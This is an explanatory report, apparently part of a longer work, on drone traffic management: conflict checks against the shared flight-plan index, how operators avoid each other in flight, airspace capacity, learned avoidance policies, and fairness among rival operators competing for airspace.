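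The simulated providers accepted a plan only after comparing it with every existing plan that the index listed. If the picture changed during the comparison, they started again, making at most five attempts per plan. Jessen then shortened the period in which the 40 new plans arrived, to test the checks under a sharper burst.

When the 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds, 95% of the checks took close to 30 seconds or less. A 30-second check would use nearly half the time available to the drone in the air, and the operator would still have to work out a new route, approve it and send it to the drone in the time left. Jessen concludes that this way of coordinating may not suit heavier traffic, and that providers need a way to take turns or put urgent flights first.

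Forty filings in 30 seconds is a light load for the index itself. Nunes and colleagues ran the InterUSS index on a small virtual machine with four processor cores and sent it filings from a server in another Brazilian state. At rates up to 30 filings a second, more than 20 times Jessen's rate, the typical response took about a tenth of a second. Filings began to fail at 40 a second, when about 10% were lost, and the failure rate reached 22% at 50 a second. Brazil's peak national demand in 2024 was about nine requests a second.

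The Brazilian team, however, staggered the times of its test plans so that no two would overlap, which made the measurement cleaner but also removed the races. The test correctly indicates that the index has plenty of capacity. But the delay in Jessen's scenario comes from the providers repeating their work, which a load test of the index alone cannot detect.

If the slowest plans in Jessen's simulation used all five attempts, each attempt took about six seconds. Faster software would shorten every check and leave less time for another plan to arrive and force a restart. The system could then absorb a larger burst of plans, but it would still fall behind if they arrived fast enough.

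InterUSS is trying to make the index faster. Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to DSS performance and scalability* reports that the project is load-testing the index and exploring a new method, based on the Raft algorithm, for keeping its copies in agreement. Users at the 2026 meeting it covers asked for clear documentation of how much traffic the index can handle. A faster index would shorten each check, but the restarts would remain because the version-number rule causes them.

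American operators have a partial form of the priority that Jessen recommends. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, gives the company a deadline of 6 March 2026 to support new shared rules with two priority levels. A high-priority flight may overlap a low-priority one, even if the low-priority flight is already under way. This can save an urgent flight from refusal, but its provider must still show the current version numbers of nearby plans, so the request can fail if another provider files or changes one of those plans first.

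When a drone has strayed, its provider can file its temporary blocks without listing any version numbers, so the warning does not have to wait for a check. But each filing or later update to the blocks changes the shared picture, so checks already under way in that area have to start again. If the operator has lost control, that area may be most of a city. The provider still needs current version numbers to file the conflict-free plan that returns the flight to normal.

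### The faster connection gets the airspace

In a second experiment, Jessen varied the speed of the second provider's connection to the index. With the original connections, the index never accepted one particular flight handled by the first provider. As Jessen slowed the second provider's connection, the index accepted that flight more and more often, although the flight itself had not changed.

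The cause is a chain of conflicts between plans. For example, plan C might overlap both plan A and plan B, while A and B are far apart. If C reaches the index first, both A and B fail. If B gets there first, C fails and A has a clear route. A's chance of success therefore depends partly on how quickly someone else files a plan that doesn't overlap it. In Jessen's scenario, some conflicts were one step removed, as in this example, and others were two steps removed.

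First come, first served therefore favors the provider that finishes its check and reaches the index first, which may not be the one whose customer asked first. Jessen points out that a company could gain an advantage by moving its computers closer to the index. A provider with a congested connection, or one under attack, would lose flights through no fault of its customers.

Both results come from a single scenario with two providers and one copy of the index. Jessen wrote the software to follow F3548-21, but companies use different software, and the whole test ran on one computer with a simulated network. The simulated providers did not negotiate or look for another route when a plan conflicted. In practice they would, so more flights would eventually be accepted, but each new route would need another check and add to the burst. Jessen lists validation of the results as future work. The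 mechanism follows from the rules and is likely to appear in any system that uses them, but the 30-second figure could be very different in other systems.

### One provider or several

*Empirical Evaluation of Federated Unmanned Traffic Management Architectures* (2026), a simulation study, reports fewer conflicts with several providers than with a single provider when traffic was heavy.

The simulation ran 20, 60 or 100 flights an hour, with average message delays of 0.2, 1 or 5 seconds, and repeated each combination three times. The table gives the average number of conflicts per run at 100 flights an hour. The safety score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as conflicts, alerts, lost messages and delay increase.

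| Message delay | Conflicts, one provider | Conflicts, several providers | Score, one provider | Score, several providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 29.3 | 26.3 | 0.791 | 0.766 |
| 1 s | 44.0 | 29.0 | 0.637 | 0.818 |
| 5 s | 31.3 | 28.0 | 0.755 | 0.720 |

The study's main result is in the middle row, where several providers had 34% fewer conflicts than a single provider. In the other two rows the reduction was only about 10%, and the safety score was slightly worse. The single provider also did worst at the middle delay, which is odd because a longer delay should not reduce conflicts. Each setting had three runs, with a standard deviation of 11 around the average of 29, so much of the 34% reduction could be due to chance.

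The result for light traffic is even weaker. At 20 flights an hour and the shortest delay, conflicts rose fourfold with several providers, which the study attributes to the extra time spent on coordination. But the averages of 0.33 and 1.33 correspond to only one and four conflicts across three runs, and the reported spread implies that all four happened in the same run.

The planning advantage of several providers over one is also hard to explain. Sharing plans between companies cannot account for it, because a single provider already has every plan. The improvement may come from an extra round of conflict resolution that the simulation included only when there were several providers. The simulation also assumed that each act of coordination took a fixed 0.1 seconds, and it had no version numbers or restarts. Its heaviest traffic was 100 flights an hour, while Jessen's burst arrived at a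 rate of 4,800 an hour. The study does not show whether several providers can handle a sudden rush as well as one could.

### When a provider or the index goes offline

The main argument for having several providers is that one failure does not stop everyone. F3548-21 calls a design fail-safe if a fault can interrupt the service without making it unsafe. In ASTM's example, a provider goes down and its customers cannot activate their flights, so drones that have not yet taken off stay on the ground.

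A provider failure is harder to handle when drones are already in the air. If the provider monitoring a flight fails, the drone can keep flying and its plan stays in the index, but other companies may not learn that it has strayed from that plan. They would then depend on avoidance equipment on the aircraft.

The outage can also affect other providers. Before accepting a plan, a provider must have received and evaluated the latest information about the airspace, and it cannot do so if the provider holding a nearby plan does not answer. The standard interface lets an authorised body mark a provider as "Down", which bars that provider from making certain changes in the index. Until someone notices the outage and declares it, the provider's status is normally "Unknown", which gives it all the rights of a working provider. ResilienX's *Security and Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems*,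 a project for the FAA, tested a system that monitors the parts of a UTM network in near real time and detects such problems.

If one copy of the index fails, providers switch to another, but a failure that cuts off most of the copies is more serious. Rios suggests that consistency, survivability and interoperability matter most for an index used in conflict detection, and notes that distributed databases must trade consistency against availability and speed. A database that puts consistency first stops accepting changes when too many of its copies lose contact, because otherwise two separated groups could each accept a plan for the same airspace.

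During an outage of the shared index, no new flight can get a plan accepted, which is safe for drones on the ground. But a drone that has fallen behind schedule in a headwind also needs the index to get a new plan, and its time limit, whether 60 seconds or some other value, keeps running. In a long outage, every delayed flight in the region could become Contingent at about the same time, and their providers could not use the index to find out whom to warn.

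## Avoidance in flight between independently built drones

Shared flight plans keep drones apart only while the plans are accurate and every aircraft nearby has filed one. Otherwise, the drones have to avoid each other in flight by changing speed, height or heading, which is called tactical separation. If two drones belong to different companies, each runs avoidance software that the other company has probably never seen.

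### From detection to the return to the route

European guidance on the risk of drone flights treats avoidance as a loop of five functions: detect, decide, command, execute and feedback. The drone safety specialist Pérez Pan, in *Strategic deconfliction is not tactical separation*, stresses that a weakness in any one can make the others ineffective. A sensor may find the other aircraft too late, the radio link may fail to deliver the command, or the drone may lack the battery or the room to carry it out. Without feedback, nobody knows whether the two aircraft are moving apart. Showing another aircraft on a traffic display completes only the detect function.

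A drone can detect others by radar or by receiving their broadcast position and speed. The simplest way to judge the danger, state-based detection, assumes that both aircraft will hold their current speed and heading. The software projects both paths forward and looks for a conflict, meaning a predicted loss of minimum separation within a set look-ahead time.

Suppose the grocery drone is flying east at 20 metres per second. Another company's drone is 258 metres further east and 156 metres to the south, flying north at 15 metres per second. Let x be the second drone's position relative to the first, (258, −156), and v the first drone's velocity minus the second's, (20, −15). The time to the closest approach is:

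t = (x · v) / |v|² = (258 × 20 + 156 × 15) / 625 = 12 seconds

The gap will then be x − 12v = (18, 24), which is 30 metres long. In *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands used a minimum separation of 50 metres and a look-ahead time of 15 seconds. By those values the drones are in conflict, because they would come within 50 metres of each other after 10.4 seconds.

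The grocery drone then chooses a manoeuvre. The Modified Voltage Potential method pushes the aircraft apart along the line that would join them at the closest approach, much as two like electric charges repel. To add 20 metres of separation in 12 seconds, it changes the grocery drone's velocity by about 1.7 metres per second. The drone slows by 1 metre per second, turns about four degrees to the right and passes behind the other one. If the second drone runs the same method, it moves the opposite way and the two pass about 70 metres apart. With only three seconds left, the velocity change would have to be more than four times as large.

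The velocity obstacle method finds all velocities that would lead to a conflict and makes the smallest change that moves the drone's velocity outside that set. This disturbs the flight as little as possible but leaves no safety margin.

Once the danger has passed, the drone has to return to its route, but turning back too early can recreate the conflict. The TU Delft researchers suggest a traffic rule to prevent this, under which an aircraft that is not in conflict may not change its speed, height or heading in a way that would cause one within the look-ahead time. In the example, the grocery drone has moved 16 metres sideways and fallen 12 metres behind schedule, which a block 100 metres wide can accommodate. A later and sharper manoeuvre could take it out of its operational intent, making the flight off-nominal.

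### When the positions are slightly wrong

The arithmetic above assumes perfect knowledge of where both drones are. With realistic errors, state-based detection is probabilistic. The TU Delft researchers found that the chance of detecting a conflict is below 50% when it first comes within the look-ahead time. An error is about as likely to push the predicted conflict just beyond the time limit as to bring it inside, and some errors make the drones appear to miss each other. The software checks again with every update, so it usually detects a missed conflict a second or two later, with less warning time.

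The researchers then simulated pairs of drones flying at 20 and 15 knots (about 10 and 8 metres per second). Each drone was sent new position data once a second, and each update had an 80% chance of arriving, so three in a row would go missing about once in 125 tries. Across 50,000 repetitions of each set-up, the voltage method prevented more losses of separation than the velocity obstacle method and left wider gaps. Its advantage was greatest when the drones approached each other slowly. The velocity obstacle method chooses a velocity only just outside the unsafe range, so a small error can put the drone back into conflict or make it change which side it passes on partway through the manoeuvre.

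These results are probably a little optimistic. The paper says its position error stays within 30 metres 95% of the time, but it used a standard deviation of 6.1 metres in each direction, which keeps 95% of errors within 15 metres.

### Different sensors, different rules

If one drone can detect others at 1,000 metres and another at 750 metres, and they fly towards each other at 20 metres per second each, the first has 25 seconds of warning and the second has under 19. If the first has the right of way and holds its course, the second has to avoid the collision within its shorter warning time.

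Differences in rules can cause more serious problems. Some methods, such as Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, have each aircraft make half the correction. Others, such as the Selective Velocity Obstacle, require only the aircraft without priority to give way. In the example, the pair needs 20 more metres of separation. If the grocery drone adds its 10 metres and the other drone holds its course because it has priority, they pass 40 metres apart, less than the 50-metre minimum, even though both followed their rules correctly.

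Repeated checks correct much of this shortfall. A second later, the grocery drone detects that the gap is still 10 metres too small and makes up half of that, then half of what remains at each later check. If it has 12 seconds to act, the gap ends up close to 50 metres, but two or three seconds are not enough.

Rules that give priority to whichever drone is closer to a crossing can fail when two drones are almost equally far from it. Each drone calculates the distances from its own data, so with small errors, both may calculate that they should go first.

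### Whether shared plans are enough

In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and Robinson Helicopter, a maker of light helicopters, disagree over how far operators can rely on plans agreed in advance (strategic deconfliction) and how far aircraft must adjust to each other in flight (dynamic deconfliction). Wing's deliveries around Dallas already use shared plans, while a helicopter pilot in uncontrolled airspace files no operational intent.

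The main argument for relying on flight plans is that planning can prevent collisions. In simulations of Denver, strategic deconfliction removed about 99% of collisions between drones when every flight took part, without adding sensors to the aircraft. Flights that keep to their plans are also predictable, whereas any swerve can disrupt the plans of nearby drones.

The case for avoidance in flight starts with aircraft that share no data about themselves. Pérez Pan points out that such an aircraft may be flying lawfully without compatible electronics, or that one surveillance source may detect it while another misses it. The FAA warns pilots that some aircraft carry neither a transponder nor the equipment to broadcast their position, so they will not appear on a cockpit traffic display. The display can therefore be empty even when aircraft are nearby. Planning software cannot route a flight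 around an aircraft it has no data on. Pérez Pan adds that planning, live monitoring and avoidance may all rely on one feed of traffic data, so a single failure can disable all three.

Pérez Pan regards planning and avoidance as complements, and the evidence supports that view more strongly for some encounters than for others. Plan-sharing alone is clearly inadequate against helicopters and light aircraft, because a large and unknown share of them do not participate. Between drones, it prevents most conflicts if nearly all flights participate. That benefit shrinks quickly as flights drop out, so a few operators outside the system could make in-flight avoidance necessary between drones as well.

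According to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*, Skypuzzler is developing a "digital air traffic controller" to provide tactical deconfliction as traffic grows beyond today's relatively low density. A central service could track more of the traffic than any one drone can, but drones would again depend on a working radio link and a single organisation.

### How one manoeuvre causes another

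Avoiding one conflict in flight can create another, and this becomes more likely as traffic grows. Suppose a third drone, not involved in the original conflict, is flying east beside the grocery drone, 60 metres to the south. When the grocery drone turns four degrees to the right, it comes within 50 metres of the third drone after about eight seconds. The third drone then has to move, which may bring it too close to a fourth.

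Researchers measure these chain reactions with the domino effect parameter (DEP). They simulate the same traffic twice, once with avoidance switched off and once with it on, and count the conflicts in each run:

DEP = (conflicts with avoidance on ÷ conflicts with avoidance off) − 1

If avoidance manoeuvres raise the number of conflicts from 1,000 to 1,300, the DEP is 0.3. This is a net figure, because manoeuvres also remove some conflicts that would have happened later. An increase of 300 could mean 300 new conflicts and none removed, or 500 new and 200 removed. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, so a positive DEP means the system has more conflicts to resolve, but there may still be fewer actual losses.

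*Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, TU Delft, 2017) explains how the DEP grows. Each time an aircraft detects and resolves a conflict, it searches an extra stretch of airspace, where it may find another conflict. If every conflict leads on average to x more, 1,000 original conflicts cause 1,000 × x new ones, which cause 1,000 × x² more, and so on. The total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − x), and the DEP is x ÷ (1 − x). In the example, x is about 0.23, so the 1,000 conflicts lead to about 231 more, then 53, then 12, until the total reaches 1,300.

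In this model, x is roughly the traffic density divided by a maximum density, which the researchers define as the airspace's theoretical capacity. The following table applies the formula to 1,000 original conflicts.

| Density as a share of capacity | DEP | Conflicts with avoidance on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1,111 |
| 23% | 0.3 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 3 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 10,000 |

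At full capacity, every aircraft is always in conflict with another. Long before that point, small increases in traffic cause large increases in manoeuvring. Sunil and colleagues say that society would not accept operations near the limit, and that weather and economics would lower the limit further. They offer the capacity figure for comparing designs.

### Measuring the capacity of the sky

To test the formula, Sunil and colleagues ran 600 simulations with 25 to 1,000 airliners in the air at once, all at the same height in a square 500 nautical miles (926 kilometres) across. The airliners flew direct routes at 550 knots and used the voltage method to avoid each other. The capacities below come from putting the study's settings into its formula. An area of 10,000 square nautical miles is about 34,300 square kilometres.

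| Setting | Minimum separation | Look-ahead time | Extra distance searched per conflict | Theoretical capacity per 10,000 square nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5 nautical miles | 5 minutes | 46.7 nautical miles | 147 aircraft |
| Half the look-ahead time | 2.5 nautical miles | 2.5 minutes | 23.8 nautical miles | 295 aircraft |
| Double the separation | 5 nautical miles | 5 minutes | 47.6 nautical miles | 72 aircraft |

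Nearly all of the extra distance comes from looking ahead. At 550 knots an aircraft covers 45.8 nautical miles in five minutes, so the manoeuvre itself adds less than one nautical mile in the baseline setting and less than two with double the separation. Halving the look-ahead time therefore doubles the capacity, because the software finds fewer distant conflicts to react to. It also leaves less time to react, so the aircraft must turn more sharply.

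The formula matched the simulations well in the first two settings. With double the separation, its estimate was about 53% too low. The researchers attribute this to avoidance manoeuvres that pushed some simulated aircraft over the edge of the square, where the software deleted them along with the conflicts they would have caused. When they used only the less crowded runs, the formula was about 95% accurate.

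The study did not simulate drones, but its model is expected to give a first estimate for urban traffic with smaller separations. For long periods, the capacity formula reduces to one divided by the product of the minimum separation and the extra distance searched. A drone flying at 20 metres per second with a 15-second look-ahead time searches about 300 metres, so a 50-metre separation gives a capacity of about 67 drones per square kilometre at one height. A quarter of that density, about 17, would produce a DEP of 0.33. By this estimate, open suburban airspace has plenty of room left. But the model assumes that drones fly straight in every direction at equal speed, run the same software and know each other's positions perfectly.

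Sunil notes in the doctoral thesis *Analyzing and Modeling Capacity for Decentralized Air Traffic Control* that nobody had put the idea of aircraft separating themselves into operation after more than two decades of research. On the technical side, Sunil attributes this to poor understanding of airspace design, safety and capacity.

### Streets, wind and late departures

In cities, buildings and streets leave drones much less freedom to manoeuvre than the formula assumes. *Limitations of Conflict Prevention and Resolution in Constrained Very Low-Level Urban Airspace* (Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues) simulated drones following the streets of central Vienna. The drones could not swerve, so they avoided each other by changing speed. Traffic was light, averaging three to seven drones over 4.4 square kilometres, under 1% of the capacity the open-sky formula gives for the simulation's settings.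 Even so, when all the drones flew at one height, switching avoidance on substantially increased the number of detected conflicts.

The street layout explains most of the increase in conflicts. A speed change that solves a conflict on a straight road may stop working when one of the drones turns a corner, and the software then counts the same pair again. When one drone follows another, slowing down may only postpone the conflict beyond the 10-second look-ahead time. Drones on two parallel streets can also appear to be in conflict where one street bends, although their routes never meet. Many of the extra conflicts were therefore repeats or false alarms, so the increase is a poor measure of true chain reactions. But a drone that brakes for a false alarm still disturbs the traffic behind it.

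Separating the traffic by height helped. The team put traffic on streets running mainly north and south in one layer and traffic on streets running mainly east and west in another, with a layer for turning in between. With these layers, the number of conflicts was similar whether avoidance was on or off.

Planning and avoidance can also work against each other. Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations*, describe a feedback loop in which wind or a late departure puts drones off schedule, they meet at junctions where the plan had kept them apart, and the avoidance manoeuvres delay them further. They tested remedies in 660 simulated scenarios over Vienna, with 120 new flights a minute and more than seven million flights in total.

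One planning method gave each drone an exact time of arrival at every junction. The other allowed only one drone through each junction at each height in a window of 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and left any remaining conflicts to in-flight avoidance. Under this looser method, at least 80% of flights could still take their shortest route.

Exact timetables worked well in steady wind, because drones could adjust their speed to stay on time. But when 30% of flights left late, the drones flew faster to catch up, and losses of separation rose. With the looser limits, safety was much the same however late the flights were. The safest combination used 20-second windows and a cautious avoidance rule, under which a drone considers every street that another drone might take and, if it does not have priority, stops before the junction.

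The cautious rule led to far fewer losses of separation, but those that remained were more severe on average. The simulated wind was also simple, with one speed and direction for the whole city in each run. The main result is still persuasive because it has a clear cause. When a plan has no slack, one late drone causes problems for every other drone on its route.

### Two fleets that learned to avoid each other

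In all these simulations, every drone follows the same avoidance rule. In practice, companies will write their own, and some may use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to increase a score. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from George Washington University and Purdue University, tested whether two such fleets can share the sky safely.

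The simulation covered Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Two companies flew ten drones each along fixed routes of 10.3 kilometres, from near large shops to residential areas. The routes deliberately converged. One route from each company joined at each of two merging points, and all four routes then met at a single intersection. Company A's drones had the speed range of Wing's Hummingbird, up to 45 metres per second, and could detect other drones at 1,000 metres. In the unequal tests, company B's drones matched Amazon's MK30, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, weaker acceleration and a detection range of 750 metres.

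Each company trained one policy for its whole fleet and could not see the other company's. A policy is the software that turns what a drone detects into an action. Every three seconds, a drone could speed up, slow down or hold its speed, but it could not turn or change height. It received the position and speed of nearby drones and considered only those due to reach the next shared point before it did.

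The score penalised a drone most heavily for coming within 100 metres of another, which the study counts as a near miss. Both drones then left the simulation. The score also included smaller penalties for gaps under 500 metres, abrupt speed changes and time spent flying, and a bonus for reaching the destination.

When both companies used learned policies, their scores levelled off after about 1,200 of the 2,500 training runs, and near misses became rare but did not disappear. Sharifi and colleagues call this an equilibrium, meaning that behaviour had stopped changing much. They do not prove that neither company could do better by changing its policy. For comparison, they tested a fixed set of avoidance rules modelled on conventional air traffic practice. The table gives averages per run of 20 flights.

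| Drones | Company A | Company B | Near misses | Flights completed | Flight time, A | Flight time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Rules | Rules | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88 min | 7.13 min |
| Unequal | Learned | Learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23 min | 8.94 min |
| Unequal | Learned | Rules | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58 min | 7.60 min |
| Equal | Rules | Rules | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05 min | 5.05 min |
| Equal | Learned | Learned | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42 min | 7.54 min |
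| Equal | Learned | Rules | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46 min | 5.02 min |

Two learned policies had 71% fewer near misses than two sets of rules when the drones were unequal, and 43% fewer when they were equal. A rate of 0.22 near misses per run is still about one every 12 flight hours, which is far too many for routine service. However, the layout was deliberately difficult, and no advance planning had spread out the flights.

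Most of the remaining near misses were between drones from different companies. With equal drones, learning cut near misses among company A's aircraft from 0.19 to 0.02 per run, but those between A and B only from 0.30 to 0.26. Part of this difference comes from the map, since each merging point brings the two companies together. The difference also fits the way the policies learned, since drones in one fleet share a policy and improve together, while the other fleet's policy changes independently.

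The safest pairing was a learned policy with a fixed set of rules, probably because the rules stayed the same throughout training, so the policy had a predictable partner to adapt to. The difference is large, but the lowest figure, 0.006, is based on only a few events.

### The price in time and who pays it

The learned fleets were safer than fleets following the rules, but their flights took much longer, by almost 50% with equal drones. Sharifi and colleagues call the learned pair more efficient than the mixed one, but they judge this by the training score, and flights in the mixed pair took less time. The score deducts 0.0001 points for every three seconds of flight and 1 point for a near miss, so a drone could fly for more than eight hours before the time penalty matched one near miss. The study does not measure energy use, but longer flights drain more of the battery, leaving less charge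 for an emergency.

The study concludes that the outcome favours the company with the stronger drones. With learned policies on both sides, company B's flights took 24% longer than company A's. This comparison does not separate time lost giving way from the effect of a lower top speed. At top speed, the route takes about 3.8 minutes for A's drones and 5.7 for B's, so B would take 49% longer in an empty sky. Compared with those times, traffic delayed A's flights by about 3.4 minutes and B's by about 3.2, so the evidence that B's drones were treated unfairly in traffic is weak.

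The tests with equal drones better isolate the effect of the software. When a learned policy encountered a rule-based one, the learned policy's flights took about 9% longer. It had adapted to a policy that did not adapt to it, and its drones ended up waiting. This suggests that a company could gain time by making its drones give way less, as long as its rivals' drones keep learning to avoid them.

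The two policies stayed private, but they were trained against each other in the same simulator for thousands of runs. A company in Dallas could do this only if its rivals cooperated or it had a good imitation of their software. Each software update would also change the behavior that the other fleet's policy was trained against, and the study does not test how a policy performs with an unfamiliar one.

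### Corridors as a common rule

Another approach reduces the need for drones to predict each other's behavior. *Congestion-Aware Path Re-routing Strategy for Dense Urban Airspace* (2024) divides the airspace into height layers and zones, and limits the number of drones in each zone. In this scheme, traffic managers design the zones in advance and send the settings to the drones, and each drone decides for itself when to move sideways or diagonally around a crowded zone.

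When every drone follows this strategy, traffic forms parallel corridors that nobody planned, and more form as demand rises. The paper reports fewer conflicts and describes the extra time and energy as minimal. The Frisco drones could not spread out this way because they could change only their speed and all had to pass through the same intersection.

The corridor strategy also avoids the long training against a rival's software, since companies need to agree only on the zones, the limit on aircraft in each zone and the rule for moving aside. Its guarantee depends on companies following that agreement. If one company's drones ignore the limit, a zone can hold more aircraft than the design allows, and the other companies' drones have to fall back on avoiding them one by one.

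## Competition between operators for the same airspace

Planning rules determine who may fly, where and when, well before avoidance rules determine which drone gives way when two meet. The companies that depend on planning rules are often rivals. A delivery company wants short routes and a launch as soon as the parcel is ready. A fire or police service wants to fly at once, even if others have already booked the airspace. A service provider wants customers, so it has reason to get their plans accepted quickly. The regulator wants safety and equal access.

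Operators also differ in how much they need a particular place and time. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, compare a wedding photographer, who needs the air above the building at the moment the couple comes out, with a delivery company, which cares little which route its drone takes as long as the parcel arrives on time. Only the operator knows how much a delay would harm it, so a rule that tries to serve the most urgent flight first has to rely on operators' own reports.

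### Two depots and one corridor

Suppose two depots serve the same suburb, and restricted zones leave a single corridor into it. The corridor can take one drone every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. Depot A delivers groceries at times customers pick in advance, so it files its flight plans the evening before. Depot B delivers hot meals and files each plan when the food is ready. At lunchtime A wants 90 flights an hour and B wants 50.

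Under first come, first served, A holds 90 slots when the first lunch order arrives, and B gets the remaining 30. After a one-hour rush, 20 meals are still waiting. If A keeps flying at the same rate, the last of them leaves 40 minutes late, while A has no delays. B is delayed only because its customers order later. Both companies filed honest plans, their providers checked them correctly, and no two drones came near each other.

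Air traffic controllers usually apply first come, first served to aircraft that have physically arrived. Drone operators compete for airspace before take-off, so under the same rule their priority depends on when they request it. Campbell of Airbus calls this "first-requested, first-served" in Aviation Today's *ATM Modernization* (2023).

First-come, first-served allocation can waste airspace even when every operator is honest, because the earliest request gets priority regardless of how much each flight needs the slot. Seuken and colleagues describe a surveyor who could fly at any time of day but books early, and so blocks an urgent delivery that needs that exact route.

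### What half an hour's head start is worth

*Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, a 2020 Airbus study by Evans, Egorov and Munn, simulated two companies delivering to the same area from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. Their drones flew at 20 metres per second and had to stay 100 metres apart. The only way to resolve a conflict was to delay the takeoff of the drone whose plan was filed later. One company filed its plans up to 30 minutes before departure, while the other always filed at the moment it wanted to leave.

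At 25 requests an hour from each company, filing earlier hardly mattered, because average delays never exceeded nine seconds. At 50 and 100 requests an hour, the company that filed later still waited less than two minutes on average. At 250 an hour, when one company filed 30 minutes ahead of the other, it waited just over 30 minutes on average and its rival waited more than an hour and 45 minutes. When both filed at take-off time, their delays were about equal.

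The study also simulated two air taxi companies sharing seven landing sites. At the highest demand, the company that filed early waited about one minute, and the company that filed late waited more than 20.

The study's simulation adjusted only departure times, whereas a real planner could also change a route or height, which would shorten the delays. But the simulation also left out return flights and compared exact flight paths rather than blocks of airspace, so it needed less room than real traffic would and produced shorter delays. Its busiest case, 500 flights an hour over one area, is more than twice the average hourly rate for the entire United States in mid-2026.

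Delay climbs steeply once routes cross often. In a small simulation in *Conflict-Free Flight Scheduling Using Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing for Urban Air Mobility* (Hemmati, Ayalew and colleagues, 2025), average delay rose by 90% when the number of aircraft on crossing routes went from four to seven. Seven aircraft can leave in 5,040 orders, and first come, first served sets the order without regard to the total delay.

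### Putting a number on fairness

Evans and colleagues scored fairness by converting each company's average delay into a cost and dividing the geometric mean of the costs by their ordinary average. For two companies with costs P₁ and P₂, the score is:

E = √(P₁ × P₂) ÷ ((P₁ + P₂) ÷ 2)

The score is 1 when costs are equal and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The cost grows with the square root of the delay for delays under one minute, in proportion to the delay from one to five minutes, and with the square of the delay beyond that, because companies hardly notice a few seconds but cannot tolerate long waits.

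The fairness score depends heavily on the chosen cost function. Delays of 30 and 105 minutes score about 0.83 if cost is proportional to delay and about 0.53 if it grows with the square of delay. With proportional costs, the simulation scored 0.85 at the heaviest demand and 0.35 at the lightest, so a gap of a few seconds ranked as much less fair than a gap of more than an hour. This happened because the early filer's delay in light traffic was close to zero, which makes any ratio to it large. A regulator that relied on one such score could easily act on the wrong cases.

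The study's proposed remedy is a freeze time, borrowed from the way controllers fix landing slots. Operators would gain nothing by filing earlier than the freeze time, and after it, later requests could not displace an accepted plan. With a freeze time of 250 seconds, the fairness score stayed at 0.95 or above in every case simulated. A freeze time would remove most of depot A's advantage, but the corridor would still be 20 slots short, and another rule would have to settle conflicts among plans filed before the freeze. The wedding photographer would also have no firm booking until minutes before the ceremony ends.

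### Booking more than a flight needs

In most proposed systems, operators can reserve airspace for free and cancel later. Seuken and colleagues argue that once airspace is crowded, a self-interested operator should reserve as much as it can, as early as it can. For example, depot A could book all 120 slots the evening before and release 30 at noon. Another depot, B, would end up with the same number as before, but only if A released them early enough for B to use.

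An operator can also book too much space for a single flight. Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues warn in *Tradeoffs between Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management* (2020) that an unfair system may encourage companies to file fake missions or exaggerate their drones' limitations. The 95% conformance rule doesn't prevent overbooking, because a drone in an oversized block easily meets it. Other providers can't tell an oversized block from a cautious one.

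Some companies may care more about harming a rival than helping themselves. Seuken and colleagues describe an operator that takes long detours to fill part of the airspace and stop a competitor from flying, and report similar behaviour in crewed aviation.

Crewed aviation also shows that operators stop reporting honestly when it hurts them financially. Evans and colleagues recount that the FAA once assigned arrival slots at congested airports purely by estimated arrival time. An airline that reported a delay or cancellation lost its slot, so airlines stopped reporting delays and cancellations. The FAA and the industry then changed the rule so that they could keep those slots for other flights, which gave airlines a reason to report accurately.

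Some regulators plan to collect data and correct any abuse they find. Seuken and colleagues consider this a poor safeguard and give school admissions as an example. When parents can gain by ranking a school that is likely to accept their child above the one they prefer, the records make it look as if nearly everyone gets their first choice. Similarly, if depot B stops filing plans it expects to be refused, the data will show few refusals.

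### Priority for emergency flights and other classes

Under priority classes, a higher-class flight gets the airspace even if the operator of a lower-class flight asked first. The people whom Seuken and colleagues interviewed agreed that flights in the public interest, such as police and emergency flights, must come first. These flights cause little disruption while they are rare. One fire service drone in the full lunchtime corridor takes one slot and delays each later flight by 30 seconds until the next empty slot.

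The rule rewards operators who claim a higher priority class than they deserve. Police status is hard to fake, but "medical" could cover both a blood delivery and a routine prescription. A class stays meaningful only if it is narrow and easy to check, or expensive to use.

Under a permanent ranking of ordinary operators, aircraft with lower priority necessarily bear more of the detours, according to *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021). Because changing an aircraft's rank during a flight may be unsafe, the paper suggests updating ranks between flights, so that an aircraft that has flown long detours moves up. Similarly, Evans and colleagues found that outside aviation, people accept points that anyone can accumulate more readily than a fixed order in which one claimant always beats another.

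### Sharing slots among companies

Another approach is rationing, which limits how much of a crowded resource each operator can have. The table shows several rules applied to the lunchtime corridor, including two in which depot A manipulates the outcome.

| Rule | Depot A (wants 90) | Depot B (wants 50) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 90 | 30 |
| In proportion to requests | 77 | 43 |
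| In proportion, but A requests 180 | 90 | 26 to 30 |
| Equal shares, with unused slots passed on | 70 | 50 |
| Equal shares, but A splits into two companies | 80 | 40 |

Rationing airspace in proportion to requests rewards exaggeration. If operator A doubles its request, it gets everything it wants, and operator B ends up no better off than under first come, first served. Equal shares remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they encourage operators to split into several companies, and they give a company with one flight a month the same share as one with thousands a day.

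### Congestion management protocols

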